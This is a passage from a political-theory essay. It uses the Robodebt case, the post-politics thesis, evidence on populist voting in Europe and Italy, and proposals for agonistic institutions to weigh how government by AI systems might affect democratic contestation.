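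The government at first treated complaints as a minor problem in a large operation. In January 2017 Christian Porter, the social services minister, said that 169,000 letters had led to only 276 complaints, or 0.16 per cent. Many people who phoned Centrelink could not get through. In April the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office criticized the wording of the letters, which left out the number of a dedicated helpline, but it did not settle whether averaging was lawful.

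Several groups helped the recipients be heard. Volunteers set up a website, #NotMyDebt, and published anonymous accounts from people who had each opened a letter alone, many of them assuming the mistake was theirs. Journalists reported the stories, and a Senate committee recommended in June 2017 that the government suspend the scheme. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, began ruling in March 2017 that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish rulings of this kind, and the letters continued.

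In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid challenged the method in the Federal Court. Its first client, Madeleine Masterton, sued, and the department then reduced her debt to zero, which left the court nothing to decide. Its second client, Deanna Amato, had lost her tax refund to a debt she did not owe. The government conceded her case that November, and the court declared the demand invalid.

The government promised in 2020 to refund A$721 million. The next year, Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging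 did not fit the law. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

### Was this politics or error correction?

No source discussed here applies Rancière to Robodebt, and the case does not fit his theory neatly. The recipients were mostly citizens with votes, and nobody denied that they could speak. They won in an ordinary court, under a law that already required the state to establish a debt before collecting it. Dillon, in *The Polemical Politics of Jacques Rancière*, explains that a wrong in Rancière's sense concerns who belongs to the community, which no rule can settle for good, and does not come from miscalculation or missing data. Robodebt's averaging was a miscalculation, and it was repaired with more complete data. Since December 2020 Centrelink has received employers' payroll data as they pay wages.

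On the other hand, error correction is a poor description of the years before 2019. The government's lawyers knew the objection before the first letter went out, and a tribunal member repeated it in 2017, but the government had no reason to act on it. Correcting individual debts even protected the method, because recipients who won at the tribunal, or whose debts were dropped when they sued, no longer had a debt to contest. The system could record that a person's figures were wrong, but not the campaigners' objection that recipients should not have to disprove a debt the state had never proved. Like the women of 1849, recipients lacked in practice a right they had on paper. "Not my debt" also worked somewhat as "proletarian" had for Blanqui, because anyone with a letter could adopt it and so turn a private embarrassment into a public matter.

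So the case supports Rancière's claim that officials can understand every word of a complaint without treating it as an argument. It gives less support to his account of how people overcome this, because the recipients needed lawyers, reporters and a stubborn tribunal member. Çiğdem Çıdam (2021), in *In the Street*, warns that Rancière's focus on moments of disruption opens him to the charge of reducing democratic politics to "immediate acts of negation" and neglecting the work of such intermediaries. In an interview in *Democracies against democracy*, however, Rancière (2014) denied ever having said that politics consists of brief upsurges that lead nowhere. His theory can therefore accommodate a three-year campaign, though it still doesn't explain much about who does the work of sustaining one.

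A capable AI would not make Robodebt's arithmetic mistake. But it might settle individual complaints so quickly and generously that nobody would have Amato's reason to challenge the whole method in court.

### What scholars of Rancière say about algorithms

Davide Panagia, a political theorist who co-translated the "Ten Theses" into English, distrusts the idea that algorithms simply dominate people. *The Algorithm Dispositif (Notes Towards An Investigation)* (Panagia, 2019) compares that idea to the "influence machine", a Viennese psychoanalyst's name for the hostile device that some of his patients believed controlled their minds. Panagia thinks critics learn nothing new by saying that Amazon recommends books to make money. He is more interested in how a recommendation connects a reader, her past purchases and a taste she may not have yet. In his view, algorithms are political because they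 arrange the world that people perceive and share, and domination is only one possible result. The essay does not mention Rancière, though its concern with how things become perceptible is close to his.

Panagia writes in *After Free Speech* that "algorithms generate outputs, they do not represent realities". He compares them to hunting dogs because they track data and adjust to a target without needing an accurate picture of anyone. Algorithms also depend on people moving freely, since movement supplies the data. This dependence complicates the comparison with a police order, which assigns each group its place. Rancière's officer has to clear demonstrators off the street, but a system that tracks them gets data whether they stay or leave.

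Panagia's description fits advertising and share trading better than it fits government. Robodebt did represent reality, since the government claimed that a particular person had earned a particular sum in a particular fortnight, which gave her something to disprove. The description would fit a later kind of administration that sent no demand and only adjusted each person's payment according to a constantly changing score. In *The Violence of the Algorithm*, an interview with Evans, Panagia says he does not think algorithms offer new forms of violence as such. That is reasonable, but people may find an old kind of harm much harder to contest when no official has told them anything false.

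Other work uses Rancière's vocabulary more directly. *Beyond the Digital Public Sphere* argues that designers who try to make social media ethical often assume, with Habermas, that they can encode democracy as a procedure for valid discussion. It asks what entitles them to set the conditions of democratic exchange, and proposes starting instead from Rancière's ideas of disagreement and the distribution of the sensible. This is a good question, but it also applies to designers who follow Rancière, since they would still choose where disagreement could occur. *The Algorithmic Aesthetic* (2025) says that the crisis of public debate goes beyond disinformation and involves a "reorganisation of the sensible".

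*Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026), which draws on Hannah Arendt, criticizes the search for an algorithm's politics inside its code. It traces this search to Plato's belief that appearances hide a truer reality, and argues that politics concerns how a common world appears to many different people. Robodebt partly supports this view. Publishing the code would have changed little, because anyone could understand dividing by 26 and the secret that mattered was the legal advice.

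### A count that can revise itself

An administration would be a complete police order in Rancière's sense if people could appear in it only as it had already counted them. According to Syndicate, Chambers holds that politics and police always blend. If so, no order is ever complete, but that is little comfort to people living under one that comes close. The practical question is whether a system that registers every complaint can also register a new way of describing what is wrong.

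AI systems may be able to produce new descriptions of a situation, though critics often assume that they cannot. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021), another essay based on Arendt, contrasts algorithmic decisions with those of equals who exchange arguments and sometimes bring something new into the world. This is a fair description of the Robodebt software, which could change the income figures on a recipient's file but not its definition of a debt. It is a weak objection to systems that change their own categories. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade 2023) describes machine learning as a means of classification that also adjusts itself through feedback, somewhat as a market does. A system that processed the #NotMyDebt stories might well detect that casual workers were getting false debts, and might even infer that the agency had reversed the burden of proof. A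 case against AI administration that depends on machines never producing a new description could therefore easily fail.

The remaining objection concerns what happens after the system has the description. If the French state of 1832 had had such a system, and it had grouped the thirty million people Blanqui spoke for under the label "proletarians", the register would have contained Blanqui's word before he said it. The proletarians would still have had no vote. When the judge let the clerk write the word down, he conceded a point to someone who had argued with him. No one concedes a point when a system updates its own categories, and the system can drop the category a week later if another one predicts better.

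An AI administration could also reclassify people so often that no group lasted long enough for its members to recognize one another as a group. Centrelink had a list of everyone it had written to, but the recipients found one another only when volunteers collected their stories.

If the people in a new category can meet, object to the label and force a change in the rules, much of the complaint against self-revising AI disappears. Such an administration would still be a police order, but an open one, and better than most by Rancière's standard. The complaint is therefore less about perception than his account suggests, and closer to Lefort's concern with who may compete for power. Dillon's point about membership also survives, because although a system can revise its categories for the people it covers, no amount of data about them will show whether it should have covered somebody else.

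### A machine with the best title to knowledge

Plato ranked knowledge highest among the titles to rule, and democrats have usually resisted this claim by pointing out that experts disagree, protect their own interests and make mistakes. An AI that outperformed every human expert would weaken the objections about disagreement and error, and perhaps the one about self-interest if it had no career to protect. If citizens rejected its plan for an epidemic and thousands died as a result, it would be hard to tell their families that knowing more gives nobody a claim to be obeyed.

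Rancière's reply holds even if the experts are right. Olsen formulates Rancière's assumption as an equality of intelligence "between all human beings", which leaves open that a machine might be more intelligent than any person. Rancière denies that a difference in knowledge makes some people fit to rule and others fit only to obey. On this view, a minister and a cleaner remain equals even if an AI surpasses both, and neither gains a right to command the other by owning or consulting it. This is a strong answer to officials who would rule in the machine's name, but it applies less to rule by the machine itself, under which the minister and the cleaner would be equal in that both obeyed.

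Rancière's argument that giving orders presupposes equality is harder to defend here. Menenius had to assume that the plebeians could understand him, and they used this assumption to get a treaty. But when the Australian government took Amato's tax refund, she did not have to understand or obey anything. An administration that acts directly on people's accounts, doors and payments need not assume that they can understand it, so they lose the opening that the plebeians had. A machine that explains its decisions would restore part of that opening, provided that somebody had to answer when people argued back.

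Rancière would distrust the explanations too. In his book on Jacotot, he argues that a teacher who explains everything also teaches the pupil that she could not have understood alone. A patient and nearly always correct AI could teach a whole population this lesson. Yet Jacotot gave his students two texts to compare. By analogy, an AI could give citizens the likely effects of several epidemic plans, with the evidence for each, and leave them to choose.

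This use respects the assumption of equality, but the citizens may choose badly, and Rancière does not help anyone measure that risk. The Athenians, whose lottery he admires, elected their generals instead of choosing them by lot, because they thought command in war required ability. A general's knowledge gave citizens a reason to vote for him, and they could dismiss or prosecute him if he failed.

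## The post-politics thesis and the evidence on populist backlash

Voters who dislike the aims their experts pursue may find that no election changes those aims. Critics of post-politics argue that such voters eventually turn against the whole system, and that this helps to explain the rise of populists, who claim to speak for ordinary people against a corrupt elite.

According to the post-politics thesis, after communist governments fell in Eastern Europe in 1989, the main parties of left and right moved towards each other and accepted much the same market economy. As a result, voters could still change the government, but not the ends it pursued. People who wanted other ends, or simply a side to belong to, had no democratic outlet for their passions, which turned into hostility between enemies. This causal argument could fail at any step. Voters might not mind that the parties are alike,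 or they might mind but stay at home, or leave for new parties that treat their opponents with respect.

### Mouffe, Žižek and Crouch

In *Politics and Passions* (2002), her inaugural lecture at the University of Westminster, Mouffe argued that people were losing the ability to see public problems as choices between real alternatives. She blamed global markets, consumer culture and the collapse of communism, which had removed the frontier between political camps. Her main targets were the sociologists Ulrich Beck and Anthony Giddens, who thought that adversarial politics belonged to a disappearing industrial society. Beck expected antagonism to fade because nobody still believed they possessed the truth. Giddens's "Third Way" between socialism and free markets gave Tony Blair's Labour government much of its language.

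Mouffe replied that conflict survives such a consensus but takes a moral form. Those inside the consensus see people who reject it as backward or evil, and learn to think "not in terms of right and left, but of right and wrong". In *On the Political* (2005) she developed the case against the Third Way, using Austria as an example. Austria's two main parties governed together from 1987 to 2000, and Jörg Haider's far-right Freedom Party presented itself as the only real opposition, winning 27 per cent of the vote in 1999. When it entered government, the other European Union members reduced official contacts with Austria, which Mouffe saw as moral condemnation in place of a political answer.

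The Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek gave the idea its best-known statement in *The Ticklish Subject* (1999). Parties with rival visions of society used to compete for power, he wrote, but in post-politics technocrats and liberal multiculturalists negotiate compromises among interests. He took its motto from New Labour's view that good ideas are ideas that work. Žižek objected that an idea can work only within a framework that settles what counts as working, and he thought a truly political act changes that framework. Rehak similarly objects that an optimizing AI needs a goal before it can start. For Žižek, what post-politics shuts out returns as violence without a programme, such as skinheads' attacks on foreigners.

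Žižek credited Rancière with the idea, but Rancière has denied ever using the word "post-politics". His own term was "post-democracy", to which the British sociologist Colin Crouch gave a different meaning. In *Post-Democracy* (2004), Crouch describes countries where elections still remove governments, but rival teams of professional persuaders choose the few issues that campaigns cover. Most citizens only react, while ministers make policy in private with business. He traces this to the shrinking of the industrial working class and the growing power of global firms. Crouch thinks democracy was strongest around the middle of the twentieth century, whereas Rancière thinks there was never a democratic regime to decline from.

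These writers would expect different remedies to work. Mouffe wants parties to offer clearly different programmes. Crouch's account implies that new programmes would change little while companies kept their access to ministers, and Žižek would distrust any programme that left the market economy in place. Studies of how far apart parties stand therefore test Mouffe's version of the thesis better than Crouch's or Žižek's.

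### Moving a decision out of reach

The political economist Peter Burnham, writing in 2001 about British economic policy, defined depoliticization as "placing at one remove the political character of decision-making". Ministers keep most of their control but make it look as if someone or something else decides. After Britain joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1990, for example, ministers could tell workers that the exchange rate ruled out large pay rises.

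In 2006, the political scientists Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller sorted the methods into three tactics. The last column below extends these tactics to an AI government by inference.

| Tactic | What the government does | Example | With an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Gives an unelected body a mandate and wide discretion | Britain's Postal Services Commission | The system sets hospital budgets under a statute |
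| Rule-based | Binds itself to an explicit rule | Membership of the Exchange Rate Mechanism | Parliament fixes the weight on growth for ten years |
| Preference-shaping | Persuades people that politics cannot settle the question | Margaret Thatcher's "there is no alternative" | Officials call the system's choice "the optimum" |

Flinders and Buller thought "depoliticization" was a slightly misleading name, because the politics moves to another arena rather than ending. They also saw advantages in the practice. A central bank that does not face elections can raise interest rates at a bad moment for the government, and ministers who delegate daily decisions have more time for long-term ones. An optimizing AI government could use all three tactics of depoliticization at once, because it would be an unelected body that followed a rule and gave answers that looked like facts.

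Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, apply the concept to AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. They compare the histories of four older technologies that were also promoted as acting for users, namely ad blockers, recommender systems, automated investment advisers and spam filters. They ask who decided what each technology could run on, what it could know and what it was meant to achieve.

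Gamba and colleagues' most striking case is spam. In the 1990s and early 2000s, volunteers kept public lists of abusive senders. The criteria were fairly open, and listed senders could dispute their inclusion. As spammers became more professional, large email providers switched to classifiers trained on data only they held. Users got much cleaner inboxes, but small senders now face unexplained barriers, and an industry forum with closed membership coordinates the standards. Gamba and colleagues conclude that people's individual results can improve while their collective ability to challenge a system collapses. They admit that their cases don't show whether better filtering required that loss.

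They see the same thing starting with AI agents. In 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, which governs how agents connect to outside services. A foundation now manages it. Anyone can propose a change, but a board of companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI controls the foundation's budget and membership rules, and users' organizations have no formal standing.

Gamba and colleagues collected no data on public anger, but their spam case is a problem for the post-politics thesis. Providers took a contestable question away from the public, and no populist movement demanded it back. Perhaps most people never cared who ran the blocklists. If so, removing a question from politics leads to a populist backlash only when voters already care about it. Germany fits the thesis better. Angela Merkel called financial help for Greece *alternativlos*, "without alternative", and in 2013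 opponents of the euro rescues founded the AfD, whose name means "Alternative for Germany".

### Do voters leave when parties converge?

In Downs's model, two parties move towards the centre to win votes. In *What explains mainstream party decline across Europe?*, Spoon and Klüver (2019) examined what happens to the voters they move away from. The study used surveys taken after 30 elections in 16 European countries between 2001 and 2013, covering more than 100,000 individual vote choices. It measured the distance between mainstream parties as the standard deviation of their left–right positions, based on their manifestos. The closer the parties were, the more likely their supporters were to switch to a party outside the mainstream, even after controlling for differences among voters, parties and party systems.

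This supports the first steps of the argument, but the last step, from disappointment to hostility, looks weaker. Among the voters who switched, 36 per cent chose communist parties, 26 per cent greens, 14 per cent agrarian parties, 13 per cent nationalists, 8 per cent Eurosceptic or single-issue parties and 2 per cent regional parties. Green voters may dislike the government intensely, but green parties generally accept their opponents' right to govern. Most of these switchers seem to have found what Mouffe wanted for them, a democratic party with a different programme.

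In *Comparative vote switching*, Cohen, Krause and Abou-Chadi point out that counting only the voters a party loses can mislead, because a change that drives some voters away may attract others. In Denmark's 2019 election, for example, the Social Democrats, who had moved right, lost about as many voters to other left-wing parties as they gained from the right. The researchers therefore estimated movement in both directions across 156 elections in 18 West European countries. They measured the gap between the largest social democratic party and the largest mainstream right party on a scale where 0 meant no gap and the widest gap was about 4.

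For each unit the two parties moved closer together, mainstream parties lost a further 0.86 percentage points of the electorate to radical left, green and radical right challengers (plausible range 0.19 to 1.55). Mainstream parties also won back about 0.29 points, though that gain could easily be zero. The net loss was therefore just under 0.6 points, and Cohen and colleagues estimate an 87.5 per cent probability that convergence increases the net loss. Even with complete convergence, the expected net loss to challengers was only 2.3 points.

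The effect was clearest on the right, where mainstream parties lost voters to the radical right when the main parties converged. Social democrats both gained and lost more voters, but convergence did not explain their decline or the growth of greens and the radical left. The evidence therefore supports Mouffe's argument about right-wing populism more than a general theory that consensus drives voters to the extremes. But right-wing voters who leave a party because it moved to the centre may be angry about immigration rather than the lack of contest between parties.

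Across more than 350 elections in 22 Western democracies, anti-system parties did best when the economy was shrinking and the mainstream parties had moved closer together. Convergence may do little harm while people are getting richer, but when they are getting poorer it leaves them without a major party offering an alternative.

### Italy under Monti and Draghi

Italy has had two recent governments led by unelected experts, each followed by an election in which an outsider made large gains. Mario Monti, an economist, replaced Silvio Berlusconi in November 2011, during a debt crisis. In 2012 the political scientist Duncan McDonnell called the new cabinet a populist's nightmare. It contained no party politicians, took office under pressure from the EU and the markets, and had to cut spending and raise taxes. He expected the Five Star Movement, co-founded by the comedian Beppe Grillo in 2009,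 and the Northern League to keep exposing the mainstream parties' weaknesses.

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, became Italy's prime minister in February 2021. *Super Mario 2* (Garzia and Karremans 2021) classes his government and Mario Monti's as technocrat-led, but Draghi's had 15 party ministers alongside seven technocrats. Almost every major party supported it, though Giorgia Meloni's Brothers of Italy, which has roots in the post-fascist right, did not.

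| Election to the Chamber of Deputies | 2008 | 2013 | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Star Movement | – | 25.6% | 32.7% | 15.4% |
| League | 8.3% | 4.1% | 17.4% | 8.8% |
| Brothers of Italy | – | 2.0% | 4.4% | 26.0% |
| Democratic Party | 33.2% | 25.4% | 18.8% | 19.1% |
| Berlusconi's party | 37.4% | 21.6% | 14.0% | 8.1% |
| Turnout | 80.5% | 75.2% | 72.9% | 63.9% |

Italy's 2013 election looks like a backlash against Monti's government, but a deep recession and the corruption scandals that had damaged several parties could also help explain the result. The two big parties that had voted for his government lost almost 24 points between them, his own list won 8.3 per cent, and the Five Star Movement won a quarter of the vote at its first general election. The League opposed Monti and should have gained from a revolt against him, yet it lost half its share after a scandal over party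 funds.

Italians did not seem to object to Monti himself. *Technocracy, Trust and Democracy* (Merler 2019) treated his appointment as a natural experiment and found that Italians' satisfaction with democracy and hopes for the economy rose at the time. *The most popular technocrat in Europe* (Wojewoda 2012) noted that a year after the appointment, Monti still had a higher trust rating than elected politicians. Voters may therefore have been punishing the parties for the state of the country rather than for letting an unelected professor govern it. Pastorella reads technocratic governments as symptoms of the decline of party democracy, which would mean that Monti's cabinet and the votes for Grillo had a common cause.

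The rise of Brothers of Italy from 4.4 to 26 per cent is weaker evidence for the thesis than its size suggests. Polls already gave the party about 16 per cent when Draghi took office, so more than half the rise came before his government. The party also took many voters from the League, which had joined Draghi's coalition. Researchers usually class Five Star, the League and Brothers of Italy as populist, and their combined vote fell from 54.5 per cent in 2018 to 50.2 per cent in 2022. Draghi's government seems to have affected which populist party people voted for more than how many people voted for one. Meloni benefited from being almost alone in opposition, as Haider had in Austria.

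Turnout is better evidence for Mouffe, who had warned that consensus breeds apathy as well as extremism. Turnout fell by nine points between 2018 and 2022, but it had been falling in earlier elections too. Her thesis is also hard to prove wrong if both angry voting and not voting count as confirmation.

Vittori, Paulis and colleagues (2023), in *Do technocrats boost the acceptance of policy proposals among the citizenry?*, ran an experiment with 5,003 Italians during Draghi's government. Each person rated five policy proposals from 0 to 10. The researchers randomly attributed each proposal to either a technocratic minister or the leader of a party that plausibly supported it.

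| Proposal | From a technocratic minister | From party leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Better online public services | 8.0 | 6.9 to 7.5 |
| Lower taxes for the self-employed | 6.6 | 5.9 to 6.0 |
| Higher taxes on the rich | 6.8 | 6.3 to 6.4 |
| Tighter entry rules for asylum seekers | 6.1 | 5.5 to 5.9 |
| Easier citizenship for children of immigrants | 6.0 | 5.7 to 5.8 |

Proposals got about half a point more support on average when they came from a technocrat. The gain was largest among people whose politics would normally lead them to oppose the proposal. Left-wing respondents, for example, objected less to a right-wing measure when an expert proposed it. The effect did not vary with distrust of parliament and parties. The experiment compared technocratic ministers with party leaders, who attract more personal dislike, and this may explain part of the difference. Vittori and colleagues chose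 leaders because in Italy they, rather than their ministers, announce party policy.

These results are evidence against the idea that people resent experts for taking over a political question. They may even explain why governments are tempted to depoliticize decisions, since doing so seems to soften opposition where it is strongest. But the respondents were rating a proposal on a screen and had not yet experienced an actual tax increase.

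### Culture, trade and the United States

Zack Grant, a political scientist at Oxford, lists many other explanations for the troubles of established parties. They include the decline of industry, the weakening of unions and other organizations linked to parties, the recession of the late 2000s, the internet, and new issues that split the older parties from within. He thinks researchers have paid less attention to convergence, so the thesis has a place among these explanations, but it is only one of many.

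One rival explanation for the populist backlash is cultural. In *Cultural Backlash* (2019), Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart argue that liberal views on gender, sexuality and immigration spread until older and less educated people felt like strangers in their own countries, and some of them turned to authoritarian populists. On this account, voters would have revolted even if left and right had kept arguing about taxes. *The changing political landscape in Europe* (Marks, Attewell and colleagues, 2020) describes a new divide over immigration and European integration. Using a European survey and data that followed the same Dutch voters over time, it finds that supporters of green and radical right parties had more structured party preferences than supporters of mainstream parties. Many of these voters may therefore have positive reasons for their choice, and may not just be protesting because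 the old parties are alike.

Mouffe could answer that immigration became the main political conflict because parties had stopped disagreeing about the economy. *Losing the Middle Ground* describes a similar dispute over why social democratic parties lost workers' votes. On the economic account, workers left because the parties had accepted the market policies of the New Labour era, while on the cultural account, new issues such as immigration drew them away. The first account implies that the parties should move left on the economy, but people who accept the second often recommend a tougher line on immigration, so a party that misreads its losses may make them worse.

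Trade offers a more concrete cause. In *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism* (2018), Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied 15 West European countries between 1988 and 2007. They measured each region's exposure to Chinese imports, based on the industries it already had, and found that voters in more exposed regions shifted towards nationalist and radical right parties. This could support the post-politics thesis as well as compete with it, because workers who lose their jobs to imports will look beyond the main parties only if none of them proposes to do anything about imports.

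The United States is the hardest case for the post-politics thesis. Democrats and Republicans in Congress have moved steadily apart since the 1970s, so American voters had a clearer choice than most Europeans when Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016. That choice also did not lead partisans to treat each other as adversaries rather than enemies. The Pew Research Center found that year that 45 per cent of Republicans and 41 per cent of Democrats thought the other party's policies threatened the nation's well-being.

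Defenders of the thesis can point to trade. Bill Clinton signed the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993 with votes from both parties, and both parties helped open trade with China in 2000. Trump attacked these agreements and defeated his own party's leaders before he defeated the Democrats. This is a fair point about trade, but it does not explain the general hostility between the parties, which grew as they moved apart. Mouffe might say that Americans are fighting over moral absolutes, which her lecture treats as a substitute for democratic conflict. She would then have to explain why a quarrel over abortion or guns is moral rather than political, without using its hostility as evidence.

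### Populists who want experts

The political theorists Christopher Bickerton and Carlo Invernizzi Accetti argue that populists and technocrats, often seen as opposites, contribute to the same kind of politics because both doubt that following democratic procedure is enough to make a decision legitimate. They also agree with Caramani that both groups want to do without parties. In *Technopopulism* (2021) they describe politicians who appeal to the people and to competence at once. One of their examples is the Five Star Movement, which attacked the political class and promised to pool the knowledge of ordinary citizens online.

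*Exploring the Causes of Technocratic Minister Appointments in Europe* (Pilet, Puleo and Vittori, 2023) tested part of this idea with data on more than 7,000 ministers, about 900 of them technocrats, in 30 European countries between 2000 and 2022. The share of populist parties in a cabinet predicted technocratic appointments better than any other factor in the study. Perceived corruption had a small effect, while polarization, swings in party support and the state of the economy had no effect.

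The finding complicates the claim that technocrats provoke populists. Populists also appoint technocrats, perhaps because they lack experienced people or want somebody to blame for unpopular measures. In Italy, populists were in government before the technocrats on both occasions. McDonnell calls Berlusconi's government populist, and Draghi followed two cabinets in which Five Star was the largest party.

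Voters' attitudes overlap in the same way. In *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, Bertsou and Caramani (2020) asked people in nine European countries about elitism, expertise and hostility to politics, then statistically grouped respondents with similar patterns of answers. About 12 per cent had a technocratic profile, and the share was 13 to 20 per cent in southern and eastern Europe.

People in the technocratic group shared the populist group's dislike of politics but disagreed with them about elites. They were better educated, more interested in politics and more trusting than the populist group, and they avoided the far left and right. Yet the populist group also strongly wanted more expertise in government, and Bertsou and Caramani conclude that "there is no Populism without Expertise".

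*Why do people like technocrats?* helps to explain the overlap by tracing technocratic attitudes partly to the belief that politicians seeking re-election give in to particular interests, while independent experts would look for the general interest. Chiru and Enyedi surveyed nine countries inside and outside Europe to study how far such attitudes depend on people's sense that they can influence politics. According to Vittori and his co-authors, Chiru and Enyedi found that people who lacked this sense were more inclined to prefer unelected experts. Technocrats may be an outlet for these people's frustration with parties rather than its cause.

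### Mouffe's left populism

Mouffe wants democrats to answer right-wing populism with a populism of the left. In *For a Left Populism* (2018) she argues that the 2008 financial crisis opened a "populist moment", when people whom the consensus had ignored began to demand a say. Right-wing populists set the people against immigrants, while she wants the left to unite workers, immigrants, feminists and others who have lost out against "the oligarchy". Like Laclau, she thinks the people in this sense does not exist until somebody builds it. The Spanish party Podemos, founded in 2014, drew on their work.

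The obvious objection is that this justifies the antagonism she fears. In *What Is Populism?* (2016), Jan-Werner Müller defines populists by their claim that they alone represent the people, which implies that their opponents don't really belong to the people. Lefort saw a similar claim in totalitarian parties. "Oligarchy" is also a strange name for an adversary, because a social democrat can accept a neoliberal's right to govern after an election, but few people would accept an oligarch's.

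Mouffe answers that the struggle should stay within the institutions of liberal democracy, and that her "people" keeps its internal differences. By Müller's definition, a movement that did both would not be populist. The dispute is therefore partly about what "populist" means, and a better test is whether such movements give up power when they lose. Greece's Syriza, often described as left populist, gave up power after it lost the 2019 election. Laclau had defended Venezuela's president Hugo Chávez, whose successor, Nicolás Maduro, claimed victory in 2024 although tallies the opposition published showed that he had lost. Greek institutions were strong enough to make Syriza accept the result, but Venezuela's were no longer strong enough to do the same with Maduro. Mouffe's strategy relies on such institutions, but drawing a frontier between people and oligarchy does little to protect them.

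The French sociologist Éric Fassin raises a practical objection. He doubts that left-wing populists can win over the far right's voters, whose resentments he thinks are of a different kind, and would prefer that they court people who don't vote. Spain offers some support for this. Podemos won about 21 per cent of the vote in 2015 and offered the kind of outlet Mouffe recommends, but the far-right party Vox still won 15 per cent in November 2019. The conflict over Catalan independence had helped Vox, so this is weak evidence about outlets in general. It does suggest that a new fight over the economy will not necessarily absorb anger about something else.

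### Predicting reactions to AI rule

Nobody has yet observed how a population reacts when an AI system chooses its policies, so any forecast extends findings about human experts. The least speculative forecast is that an AI government might begin popular if citizens saw it as expert and independent of parties. Monti began popular, and Draghi's ministers made unwelcome proposals slightly more acceptable. Early ratings would be a poor guide to the next election, though, since Monti's list and the parties that had put him in office did badly despite his early popularity.

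The risk of a revolt would depend heavily on what happened to incomes. Convergence between parties does the most damage in a recession, so the same AI might govern quietly for ten good years and then face furious opposition in a downturn. The risk would also depend on who opposed the AI. If the main parties of North and South all endorsed the system and its weight on growth, the one party that promised to switch it off would have the advantage Meloni had in 2021. The European evidence suggests that this party would more likely come from the radical right than the radical left, but that pattern may reflect recent disputes over immigration and might not hold in a dispute about AI.

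The size of the effect is much less certain. The estimated net loss from party convergence is one or two percentage points of the electorate, which would not bring down a government. The Italian swings were ten times as large, but recession, scandal and party rivalry all contributed. The evidence is therefore far from enough to show either that AI rule must cause populism or that people will accept it as long as it performs well.

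Populists might also be the ones to introduce government by AI. They appoint more technocrats than other parties do, their voters want expertise, and an AI with no party affiliation would suit a leader who calls every politician corrupt. If the results were bad, the leader could blame the AI, much as governments have blamed technocratic ministers. Opposition to the AI might then come from the established parties, contrary to the usual account of an angry public turning against experts.

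All these expert governments were also brief and easy to end. Monti and Draghi each governed for less than two years, and parliament could have removed either at any time. Studies of them therefore can't show how people respond when expert rule lasts for decades, or when the experts also run the services an opposition would need. Spam filtering has a longer history, during which people lost the ability to challenge decisions and did not revolt. If an AI government met no protest for twenty years, it might have won people's agreement to its ends or left them nowhere to voice disagreement, and its approval ratings could look the same either way.

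## Institutions and AI systems designed to keep conflict open

A government can treat silence as consent only if its opponents have somewhere to object and some chance of succeeding. Agonists argue that democracy needs such places, but critics complain that they rarely describe one. The political theorist Andreas Kalyvas found an "institutional and legal deficit" in their work, and Ed Wingenbach called the institutional proposals of Mouffe and William Connolly "frustratingly shallow". Lowndes and Paxton (2018) report these complaints and try to address them in *Can agonism be institutionalised?*

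Lowndes and Paxton begin with existing practices. The philosopher David Owen wants citizens to compete in ranking their values in public, and Lowndes and Paxton see something similar in the participatory budgeting of Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents rank spending priorities and help write the rules for doing so. They link Mouffe's contest between adversaries to referendums, which make people take sides, and to citizens' assemblies. They think the 2016 Brexit referendum fell short of her theory because voters had too little good information about the other side's case and nowhere to argue respectfully. Connolly and James Tully stress respect between people with different identities. Truth and reconciliation commissions come closest to their ideas, since people from opposite sides of a civil war tell their stories there without having to agree.

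### Can an institution stay open?

An institution can't work without settling some questions. Before residents can rank spending priorities, somebody must decide who counts as a resident and when the ranking ends. Agonists want every such decision to stay open to challenge, but as Wingenbach notes, anyone who proposes an institution limits contestation, at least for a time.

Lowndes and Paxton reply that this is a contradiction only if an institution is a fixed set of formal rules. In their view, people keep institutions going by interpreting the rules every day, and they often bend them. An agonistic designer would leave open the gaps between a rule and its interpretation, which conventional designers try to close. Lowndes and Paxton give five characteristics of a process that leaves these gaps open.

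| Characteristic | What designers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Processual | Treat the argument about a design as no less important than the result | Citizens use a reform to bring out the values behind the old rules |
| Collective | Involve many kinds of people in making the rules | Random selection, and payment for attending |
| Contextual | Let local people adapt arrangements instead of copying "best practice" | Porto Alegre kept its budget process out of municipal law |
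| Contestable | Keep both old and new rules open to challenge | Short election cycles and frequent changes of leader |
| Provisional | Treat no design as finished | Temporary experiments that are not trials of a scheme already chosen |

Every institution has gaps, even a dictatorship's, so having gaps does not make an institution agonistic. Who can use them matters more. Lowndes and Paxton praise Porto Alegre for leaving its participatory budgeting process out of the law, because people could then restructure or abandon it. In 2017 a new mayor suspended the process, using the same openness that had let residents rewrite its rules.

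The paradox is therefore real, but it need not defeat the project. A law that fixes the date of the next election closes one question so that others stay open. Designers can do the same elsewhere by making the rules that protect the losing side harder to change than other rules. Lowndes and Paxton leave to later research the harder problem of what to do about citizens who refuse to respect or listen to the other side. Mouffe faces the same problem with those she calls enemies.

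Paxton's doctoral thesis, *Agonistic democracy and the challenges of diversity* (2015), proposed an "agonistic day" that would combine all three approaches. She thinks Owen's is good at encouraging unity, Mouffe's at reviving passions, and Connolly and Tully's at improving dealings between citizens in conflict. The name recalls Deliberation Day, a national holiday that Bruce Ackerman and James Fishkin proposed so that voters could meet and discuss the candidates. Such a day could introduce opponents to each other, but afterwards the losers would live under the same government with no new means of resisting it.

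The historian Rosanvallon described more lasting powers in *Counter-Democracy* (2008). Between elections, citizens can watch officials, block measures and judge those in charge, in court or through public opinion. These powers suit opponents, who can use them without becoming the government's partners. But they are better for stopping a policy than for starting one, and an adversary in Mouffe's sense wants to govern.

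### Challenge before, during and after a decision

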